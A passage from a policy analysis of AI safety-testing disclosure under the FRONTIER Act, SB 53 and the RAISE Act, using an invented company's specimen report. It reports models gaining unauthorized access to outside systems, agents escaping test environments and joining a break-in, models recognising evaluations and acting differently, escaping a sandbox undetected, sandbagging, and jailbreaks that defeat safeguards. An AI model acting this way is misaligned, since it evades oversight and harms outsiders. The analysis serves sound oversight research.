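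A licensing statute could avoid some of this by setting criteria, a deadline and a route of appeal. Officials were still writing the rules during the events of 2026, so those events are poor evidence that a licensing agency would be equally arbitrary. They are also poor evidence that it would be as fast, because an agency that must hear objections and give written reasons needs more time than Lutnick took. The events also don't show whether holding these models back prevented an attack, which is the benefit a licensing law would have to deliver.

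## What a disclosure of safety testing would contain

When the Trump administration cleared GPT-5.6 in July 2026, the public learned that OpenAI had changed the model but not what the testers had found. A good test report would let an outsider check each step between a feared harm and the decision to release. A score alone is little help. If Tamarack, the imaginary company from earlier sections, announces that its model scored 62 percent on a biology test, nobody outside the company can tell whether that is alarming without knowing how weapons experts score on the same test. An expert might get 40 percent or 95 percent.

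In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) offer a detailed checklist for safety-testing reports, written after consulting 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 questions concern chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. STREAM grades how well a company reports a test, not how good the test was, so a clear report of a weak test can earn full marks, though readers could at least see from the report that the test was weak.

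### From a feared harm to a decision

Tamarack has to start by naming a harm more specific than "misuse of biology" so that it can be tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a voluntary report from September, distinguishes between helping someone with basic technical training make a known weapon and replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could give the basic help but could not replace the experts. A trial on biology students would provide good evidence about the risk from known weapons, but almost no evidence about whether a model could help develop new ones.

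The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a weapon, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control.

Next, Tamarack chooses a test. A benchmark is inexpensive to run and easy to repeat, but answering questions about laboratory work differs from doing it. A human uplift study measures the danger more directly because it compares how well people do a task with and without the model, usually after assigning them to groups at random. With either method, readers need to know how many questions or people the company used, how it scored the answers and what a typical question looked like.

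Readers of a disclosure also need to know whether the company altered a published test. When testing its o3 model, OpenAI changed ProtocolQA, a public benchmark about laboratory procedures, from multiple choice to open-ended questions. This made the test harder and more realistic, but it meant nobody could compare the results directly with published scores.

Some tests are too easy to rule out danger. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did so well that METR (2026) could not set an upper limit on its abilities from the tasks alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

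The testers then have to bring out everything the model can do, which researchers call elicitation. A determined user will give the model software tools, write careful instructions and try again after a failure. Suppose the model completes a dangerous step in only 5 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes 50 of them will succeed at least once about 92 percent of the time:

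**1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92**

Tamarack should state the exact version of the model it tested, the tools available, the number of attempts and the time allowed. A test that allowed only one attempt would badly understate the danger from a patient user who can tell when an attempt has worked. Tamarack should also state whether the safeguards were on, because a model that refuses to answer a question may still be capable of answering it.

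A high score means little unless testers compare it with what people can do without the model, usually with a web search. The FRONTIER Act implies the same baseline because it excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in similar form. Neither it nor S. 5616 would let Tamarack excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's frontier model gives the same one.

The choice of human comparison group can also make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, because the same model will seem more capable next to bored volunteers than next to professional virologists. STREAM includes questions about how a company recruited this group and how it got them to perform well.

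Tamarack should then switch on the model's safeguards, test again and publish both results. If it publishes only the result with safeguards, the model will look safer than it will be once somebody gets around them. For an open-weight model, the result without safeguards matters most, because users can remove them.

One measure of a safeguard is how long specialists need to defeat it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looks for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways around a model's safety rules. The time its testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is roughly a 40-fold increase, but the testers could still get past every system, and several hours is little time for an expert, who can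 then share the method.

Finally, Tamarack compares the results with a threshold, which it should have written down before anyone saw the results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, announced changes to the thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but it should then report the result under both the old and new versions.

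### A specimen report

Tamarack's report on biological weapons might look like this in miniature. Every entry is invented.

| Item | Tamarack's entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Harm | The model helps a person with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon |
| Model | Snapshot of January 11, the version planned for release |
| Test | A written planning exercise about a harmless substitute; specialists mark the answers without knowing who used the model |
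| Volunteers | 600 science graduates without specialist laboratory experience, split at random into three groups of 200 |
| Effort | 20 hours each; web search for everyone; software tools and a day's training for those with the model |
| Baseline, web search only | 40 of 200 pass (20 percent) |
| Model without safeguards | 90 of 200 pass (45 percent): a gain of 25 points, range 16 to 34 |
| Model with safeguards | 46 of 200 pass (23 percent): a gain of 3 points, range −5 to 11 |
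| Attack on the safeguards | Eight specialists, 400 hours in total; one general bypass after 130 hours, now repaired, but nobody has attacked the repair |
| Threshold, fixed on December 1 | Public release only if the top of the range with safeguards is below 10 points |
| Decision | Postpone the March 16 launch, strengthen the safeguards and repeat the trial with new volunteers |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals, which allow for luck in who ended up in each group. For two groups of *n* people with pass rates *p* and *q*, the range is:

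**(p − q) ± 1.96 × √[(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) ÷ n]**

For the safeguarded model this gives 3 points, plus or minus 8.

The range for Tamarack's safeguarded model includes 11 points of help, more than the company had decided in December to accept. The range also includes zero, so Tamarack could truthfully have written that the model gave "no statistically significant" help. Without a threshold on record, it could have published that sentence and launched the model on time.

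The size of the trial matters as much as the threshold. With the same pass rates and 300 people in each group, the top of the range would have been 9.6 points and the model would have passed. With 100 in each group, the model would have failed even if it had given no help and both groups had passed at the same 20 percent rate, because the top of the range would still have been 11 points. Tamarack therefore has to fix the number of volunteers in advance as well. Otherwise it could keep recruiting until the top of the range happened to fall below 10 points.

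The trial in the specimen takes 12,000 hours of volunteers' time, yet it measures only planning on paper. Most of the volunteers would know little about jailbreaks, so the specimen lists the attack by specialists on a separate line.

Tamarack could not safely publish every detail behind the table, because real test questions about pathogens might help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies give such details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

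### The fields each proposal would require

None of the main federal proposals for disclosure spells out anything close to the specimen.

| Filing | Who gets it, and when | What it must contain |
|---|---|---|
| "Essential information" under the 2023 framework | Users and companies that deploy the model; no date given | Training data, limitations, accuracy and safety |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, December 2023 | The Federal Trade Commission and the public, under rules the commission would write | Training data, intended uses, limitations, benchmark results, precautions against harmful answers, and computing power |
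| FRONTIER Act transparency report | The public, before or at deployment | Product details, assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and the role of outside testers |
| FRONTIER Act summary of internal use | The under secretary for AI security, in confidence, normally every three months | A summary of an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use |
| FRONTIER Act incident report | The under secretary, in confidence, within 72 hours | The date, information about the incident, why it qualifies and whether it involved internal use |

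Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework called for simple disclosures that customers could understand. A hospital choosing a chatbot might learn from them that a model often gets drug doses wrong. A biosecurity specialist would learn little from these disclosures, but the framework would also have given independent researchers access to the data they needed to evaluate a model.

Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo, both Democrats, proposed the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act. It covered far more than severe risks, with training data and copyright among its main concerns. Developers would have described their precautions on subjects ranging from medicine and elections to biological and chemical synthesis. The Federal Trade Commission would have decided how much detail to require, so developers might have had to give a full account of each benchmark test or only the scores.

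The FRONTIER Act's transparency report is the most specific about dangerous capabilities. The House text lists eleven fields, but most are ordinary product information such as the release date and supported languages. Four concern risk: each assessment of catastrophic risk, its results, how far outsiders took part, and any other steps the developer took under its safety framework. Tamarack could arguably fill in the results field with "We found the biological risk acceptable." The act would let the under secretary prescribe formats for these reports, including by regulation requiring sample sizes, baselines and ranges, but would not oblige the under secretary to do so.

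Some developers could leave those four fields empty. Hornbeam, the hypothetical laboratory with no revenue, would not need a safety framework, so it might have no assessments to include in the report it would have to publish if it released its model.

The transparency report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment. Tamarack could publish it on March 16 at the same moment it opens the model to customers, leaving no time for anyone to object beforehand. If the deployment were confidential for security reasons, Tamarack could send the report to the under secretary and delay publication. STREAM, by contrast, includes a question about how long the company allowed for interpreting its results before deployment.

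The act is stricter about honesty than about detail. A developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression" in a transparency report, although it has a defense if it acted reasonably and in good faith. If Tamarack's scientists had warned that the safeguarded model might add 11 points, Tamarack could break this rule by reporting "no statistically significant" help, even though the words were true. The rule doesn't cover the quarterly summaries or incident reports, but lying to a federal agency is a crime under general law.

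Officials would learn about a model's internal use from the quarterly summary before the model's release, though sometimes after a delay. If Tamarack sent its summaries on October 15 and January 15, officials might first read about internal use of its model 75 days after the model finished training on November 1. The act does not list what the summary must cover. Anthropic's voluntary *Risk Report* describes how the company monitors internal use, protects its weights and reviews a model before its own staff can use it. A summary under the act could include all of that or consist of a few paragraphs.

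### Incident reports and the 72-hour clock

Under the FRONTIER Act, a "critical safety incident" is any of these:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

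Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count as an incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

It is unclear whether the list covers a model that breaks into another company's computers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. The break-ins came nowhere near causing 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the list would probably cover them only as a loss of control, which the act does not define. A company could argue that a model never left its developer's control if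 it attacked the targets it was given in what it took to be an exercise. The act would be better if it defined loss of control to include any unauthorized access to an outsider's system.

The same cases show a weakness in the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline, which starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Anthropic found three of the cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and announced them on July 30. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth case, from January. A report within 72 hours of that discovery would have met the deadline, but seven months after the incident, it would have been too late to help prevent a repeat in the meantime.

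Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found no other case of similar severity. Few companies would do this voluntarily. The act would require a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it identifies incidents, but would let officials decide how thorough that process must be.

### How good the voluntary reports are

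Voluntary reports vary widely in how much they disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from researchers at Stanford and other universities, grades companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, the 13 companies averaged about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had changed many indicators and added companies, so the drop does not prove that any one company became more secretive. A high score isn't evidence of a safe model, because much of the index concerns training data, computing and use.

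STREAM is a closer match for dangerous capabilities. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each had useful details that the others lacked, but all three gave too few examples of test questions and too little detail on how the testers had elicited the models' abilities. Without this information, an outsider cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limited abilities or a poor test.

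Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* is 186 pages long. It covers misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of it for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

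They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause one, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A reader of all 186 pages could therefore still come away with too favorable a view.

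Redactions were a bigger problem in November, with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. The FRONTIER Act would also allow redactions for trade secrets, but the developer would have to describe and justify each one and send the under secretary an unredacted copy.

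Careful reports can also be wrong for a long time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic had to revise an earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. A disclosure form would not have caught the gap, but a rule requiring companies to keep testing safeguards after release might have.

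Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies describe their safety in terms too general for anyone to verify or disprove. She concludes that companies and outside investigators should concentrate on producing concrete evidence. This is a fair criticism of a phrase like "the risk is low". It applies less to a statement such as "46 of 200 volunteers passed", but nobody has a comparable trial for whether a model will try to escape human control.

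### When a truthful report misleads

Tests of a model's behavior are useful only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and run cleaner during them. Frontier models have also become good at recognizing tests, though no one programmed them to cheat.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) warns that several of the properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 percent of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A model can suspect a test and still behave normally, so the 96 percent is not a rate of deception. But testers can be sure in very few runs that they saw how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

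Suppose Tamarack runs 1,000 behavior tests and sees no misconduct. By the rule used earlier for drug trials, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3 percent. If the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, Tamarack could still truthfully say "We saw no misconduct in 1,000 tests," but a skeptical reader who counts only the other 40 would raise the limit to 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5 percent.

A report should therefore show how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behavior. Anthropic partly measured this by examining Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits. In 43 percent of the transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little or no estimate of whether the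 model then behaved better or worse, or by how much. A developer could estimate this by running the same tasks with and without the clues that reveal a test, and could publish both results.

Bad behavior in a test is stronger evidence than good behavior, even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people through their software during a cybersecurity test at AISI. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A company that dismissed such a result because the model thought it was in a simulation would omit information its readers need.

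A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge. AISI found that models could do this when told to, but had no evidence of them doing it unprompted, according to a January 2026 summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* Models can also score too high by cheating. AISI treats the amount of cheating its monitor detects as a lower bound, because the monitor may miss some.

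Weak effort by testers is a more ordinary cause of reassuring results, since after a single attempt they can truthfully report that the model failed.

The choice of which attempts to count can change a result just as much. In a simulated test with weak protections, Mythos 5.2 got out of its closed environment without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of the attempts it made, 凤凰网科技 reported. That figure leaves out the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused. Counting every run, the share is 0.36 × 0.45, or about 16 percent. The 45 percent figure is more useful for judging what the model could do if someone overcame its refusals. A company that published only the 16 percent figure would accurately report what the model did in this test but understate that danger.

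The model may also change after the tests. METR (2026) published its observations on Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but they date from September 23 and concern an early snapshot. METR disclosed both facts, so readers can allow for the difference. If Tamarack kept training its model after January 11 and then published the specimen's results without the snapshot date, the numbers would be correct only for a model that no customer would use.

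The FRONTIER Act requires a new transparency report for a new model or a "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how the developer deploys the model, such as adding a feature or releasing the weights. Extra training that makes the same chatbot better at biology may not fit that definition, and Tamarack could argue that the improved version is not a new model either.

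## Arguments for and against disclosing test results before release

People debating disclosure often combine three separate questions: whether a developer must disclose its test results, who should receive them, and how long before release. For example, a company may be willing to show its results to an official but not to publish them, or willing to publish them but not to wait two weeks before launching.

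Tamarack, the imaginary company from earlier sections, found that its model might raise novices' success at planning a biological weapon by as much as 11 points, even with safeguards on. Suppose it had kept its planned launch date of March 16. It could have kept the finding to itself, filed it confidentially with the Commerce Department, or posted it online. If it chose to disclose, it could have done so on March 2 or on launch day. The fear of teaching attackers is a good reason not to post every detail, but a much weaker reason to keep the results from officials. The fear of losing time to a rival is an argument only against disclosing on March 2.

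### What disclosure could achieve

People outside Tamarack can learn what its tests found only if someone inside tells them. California based SB 53 on this point. After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called its approach "trust but verify". Ziosi and coauthors explain that the law trusts companies to design their own precautions because they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that government bodies can check. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write better rules.

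Sometimes a developer can't disclose a problem because it hasn't noticed it. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that hundreds of the company's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face that July, over about two and a half days. It also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Even an honest filing in early July would have left out an escape that OpenAI had not noticed. A disclosure rule therefore also needs to require developers to look for such problems.

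The case for disclosing test results before release, rather than soon afterwards, is strongest for open-weight models, because a developer cannot add a filter to copies that people have already downloaded.

Competition is another reason to require disclosure. If one developer spends three extra weeks on testing and a rival doesn't, customers notice only that the rival launched first. If both must publish what they tested and how, a bank choosing between them can see what the rival skipped. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes a Google DeepMind employee who thought that only the leading companies were in a position to ease off, and who asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?" Disclosure would not force anyone to slow down, but it would make skimping on tests more embarrassing.

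Outsiders can also catch mistakes or prompt useful debate. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated as having "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of violating SB 53 by releasing the model without them. OpenAI replied that the framework required the safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law.

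The Midas Project could make its accusation because both the framework and the safety report were public. But OpenAI published the report with the model, so customers were already using the model when the dispute began.

### Who should see the results

Publishing some test results, such as answers to pathogen questions or a working method for bypassing a model's safeguards, would help attackers. Pass rates are much safer to publish. Nobody could learn how to make a weapon from the fact that 90 of 200 volunteers passed with Tamarack's unprotected model, although a thief might use that result to decide which model to steal.

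Rivals will read the reports too. They could learn a lot from the instructions and software tools Tamarack used to bring out the model's abilities, though a pass rate would not help them much. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions to METR's November 2026 assessment.

Both objections are mainly about details, so a company can often meet them by writing two versions. Tamarack might divide its report like this:

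| Part of the report | Public version | Government's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rates, group sizes and threshold | In full | In full |
| Questions in the planning exercise | One harmless example | In full |
| Tools and instructions given to the model | General description | In full |
| The bypass that specialists found | How long it took, and whether Tamarack has repaired it | The method as well |

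The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact a report, but they would still have to give their reasons and send the complete version to the under secretary for AI security. The House text lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security as grounds for redaction, and it would require developers to keep the redacted material for at least five years.

The act also allows redactions to protect a company's "risk-prevention mechanisms", which could cover almost anything about a model's safeguards. Tamarack might use this ground to hide the method of the bypass, which would be sensible. But it might also hide the fact that specialists had found a bypass in 130 hours. The under secretary may write standards for justifying redactions, but the act does not require anyone to approve the redactions before publication. A short list of results that companies can never redact, such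 as sample sizes and pass rates, would prevent the worst abuses.

SB 53 permits redactions on much the same grounds, according to the law firm ZwillGen. CSIS found that most of the state and international rules it compared let companies publish their safety frameworks in redacted or summarized form.

A confidential copy of the test results is useful only if a competent official reads it and keeps it safe. A government archive of known ways to bypass every developer's safeguards would be an attractive target for hackers. The FRONTIER Act would sensibly limit access to staff with a specific need for the information, but this would also reduce the number of people who might notice a mistake.

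Secrecy also makes it hard for the public to judge the officials. New York's RAISE Act exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California's Office of Emergency Services must start issuing yearly anonymized summaries of incidents by January 1, 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. The FRONTIER Act would require similar federal summaries from 2028. Because so few companies are covered, a summary detailed enough to be useful will often reveal which company it describes, so officials may be tempted to leave out the useful details.

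Confidential filings can also end up scattered among the states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states share them securely through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would spare each state from building its own system, but a breach would expose more reports at once.

Without a duty to file, investigators may struggle to get information from developers. California subpoenaed OpenAI in late September 2026, and the California Attorney General complains that the company answered with publicly available material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted by Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, said the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office and would keep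 sharing information.

### California's first year

Only California's law has been in force long enough to provide evidence. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

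The comparison below draws mainly on the Future of Privacy Forum and CSIS. A federal law could still override all three.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | From 2027 |
| Public report on a new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
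| Outside assessment | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | Optional, with the same disclosure | Compulsory audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations |

California Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 requires the report "before, or concurrently with" deployment, the same wording the FRONTIER Act uses. The California law specifies whether and to whom a company must disclose, but does not guarantee readers any time to review the report before launch.

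California's law mostly made an existing practice mandatory. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and give the results, but ZwillGen notes that an ordinary system card or model card, which leading companies already published with new models, can satisfy the requirement. The law adds penalties for a company that stops publishing or breaks its own framework. Large developers are those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a single maximum penalty would be less than 0.2 percent of that revenue.

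Disclosure reports can easily become a formality, with companies filling in the required headings without changing their tests. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's view that the bill "does a little, not enough". The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute fits ARI's description, since a watchdog group had to spot the apparent breach. The dispute also shows how a company can benefit from writing its own rules, because OpenAI explained what its framework meant in the same report that described the model's risks.

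SB 53 gives companies 30 days to publish and justify a material change to their frameworks. If OpenAI's explanation had counted as such a change, the company would have had to justify it. A clarification may not trigger this requirement, even when it determines whether a model needs more safeguards. A regulator could close this gap by requiring companies to settle ambiguous wording before they test a model, much as Tamarack fixed its threshold before its trial.

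The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a bigger gap in SB 53. OpenAI did not have to report it, because the law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm DWT (2025) explains. A report published at release would not have helped either, because OpenAI was still testing the models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law as a state senator, considers the omission a mistake.

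OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and in August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or testing. Its proposal, as The Next Web describes it, would cover conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack. It might not cover a model that took over another company's computers just to run its own calculations. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI's agents also misused other companies' resources.

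California sued OpenAI on November 16, but the caption of its complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The state wants a court order and money. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety precautions and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Barmann reported OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

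AEI calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The past year partly supports this view, since outsiders could use the reports to test OpenAI's claims without an official having to decide in advance what a safe coding model looks like. But the definitions in disclosure laws also go out of date, and California's definition of an incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack, less than a year after Newsom signed the law. *California SB 53* (2025) makes only a modest claim for transparency by itself, finding that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

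### Testing less to find less

Disclosure might discourage developers from testing thoroughly. Suppose Tamarack runs ten tests for dangerous abilities and finds one alarming result, while a rival runs three and finds none. If both publish everything, the rival's report looks better.

Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, developers could test less in order to have less to disclose, because the reports describe assessments that each developer carries out under its own framework, with a lot of freedom over how widely to look. It is hard to find out whether any company has cut its testing for this reason, because skipped tests produce no results that could leak.

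Lawsuits can add to the incentive to disclose less. The California complaint relies partly on OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models well and tested them in secure environments. If those assurances were false, the state should be able to hold the company to them. But another company's lawyer may read the complaint and advise saying as little as possible about monitoring.

However, a developer that skips an obvious test may release a model that hurts people and then have to explain to a court why it didn't check. This risk probably encourages testing for well-known dangers more than for unusual ones, which a company can more plausibly say it never thought of.

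A required minimum set of tests would reduce the advantage of not testing for problems. If Tamarack and its rival both had to run the same ten tests, a missing result would be a violation. The FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could include particular tests, though the act doesn't say they must. However, developers can train a model to do well on a fixed list of tests if they know what's on it. Keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly would help, as would having outsiders run some of the tests.

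States have hesitated to require outside checks. According to CSIS, California legislators added a mandatory outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Illinois kept its requirement, so in 2027 and 2028 it may be possible to compare its audited reports with those from the other states.

A law can also make it safer for companies to report bad test results. American aviation regulators waive some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations, because they would rather learn about a near miss than punish it. An AI law could similarly bar fines merely for finding and reporting a dangerous ability, but this protection should not cover a company that then releases the model without fixing the problem.

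### How long before release

A report on launch day adds no delay, so complaints about lost time apply only to a rule that makes companies wait. Such a wait is worthwhile if:

**chance of a serious flaw × chance that a reader spots it × harm avoided by fixing it before launch > cost of waiting**

Suppose each day of delay costs Tamarack $1 million, so a two-week wait before launch costs $14 million. If there is a 1 in 20 chance that the model has a serious flaw and a 1 in 10 chance that a reader notices it, readers will catch a flaw in one of every 200 launches on average. The wait then pays for itself only if fixing the flaw before launch avoids at least $2.8 billion in harm. If expert readers with the full report have a 1 in 2 chance of noticing the flaw, that threshold falls to $560 million.

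These numbers are invented, but they show how the three questions depend on each other. Two weeks' notice may be well worth having if reviewers get the complete file and include a few good biologists, but it is mostly wasted if they get only a vague public summary. The harm avoided is also much larger for open weights, so it would make sense to require a longer wait for open-weight releases than for chatbots, even though this would annoy the smaller companies and academics who rely on open models.

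Companies often argue that any delay helps China. According to The Next Web, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, says that open-source models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones. If the lead is six months, a two-week wait uses up about 8 percent of it for that release. Engineers can keep working on the next model during the wait, so the delays don't add up from one release to the next. The delay does keep useful tools from customers, which was OpenAI's complaint about the staged release of GPT-5.6.

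The total delay also depends on how often the rule applies. A company that updated its model six times a year and waited two weeks each time would lose 84 days a year. Minor updates and urgent repairs to safeguards would need an exemption, as they would under a license.

Early publication could help domestic rivals, who would learn from a public report on March 2 that Tamarack was about to launch. A confidential filing on March 2 and a public report on March 16 would avoid this and give officials time to examine the bypass and the test questions before attackers could use the model. However, independent researchers would still see nothing until launch day, and in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex an outside group raised the alarm, not an official. Letting a few vetted outside specialists read the confidential file would allow some independent scrutiny before launch.

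A short fixed deadline prevents officials from holding up a launch by never finishing their review. Under a law that requires only disclosure, Tamarack can launch after two weeks even if officials object. Two weeks' notice of GPT-5.3-Codex would have moved the argument about OpenAI's framework to late January, when the company could still have added the safeguards easily, but SB 53 would have let it launch whatever the outcome of that argument.

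## What a disclosure of energy use would contain

None of the main licensing proposals made energy reporting a condition of a license. The list of large data centers in S. 5616 would not have included their power use. The SAFE AI Act outline and the MONITOR Act apparently don't require energy reports either.

Several of the same lawmakers have written energy bills. In February 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal drafted the U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026), which would require existing data centers that draw power from the grid to request a "Zero Rate Effect Certificate". Officials would study who pays to connect the data center and how much the center adds to peak demand. In May, Schiff, who later introduced the MONITOR Act, announced a bill that would require data centers to supply their own power and have national laboratories collect data on the problem, according to Senator Schiff's office (2026).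 Representative Don Beyer, one of the three House members behind the SAFE AI Act, also sponsors the House version of Markey's energy bill.

The GRID Act's certificate comes closest to an energy license, but it applies to a building and depends on what happens to other customers' bills, regardless of which model runs inside. Safety testing and energy use may have been treated separately because a model license applies wherever the software runs, while electricity is supplied to a particular site, which often belongs to a company other than the model's developer.

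### Markey's two bills

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024* would have made it voluntary for companies to report AI's environmental effects. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would have had two years to study those effects, from mining the metals in chips to discarding old servers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards, would have gathered experts to work out how to measure them, then set up a reporting system for companies that developed or operated AI systems.

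A voluntary reporting system made some sense when nobody had agreed on what to measure. But companies with favorable figures had the most reason to report them, so the results could have made the industry look cleaner than it was.

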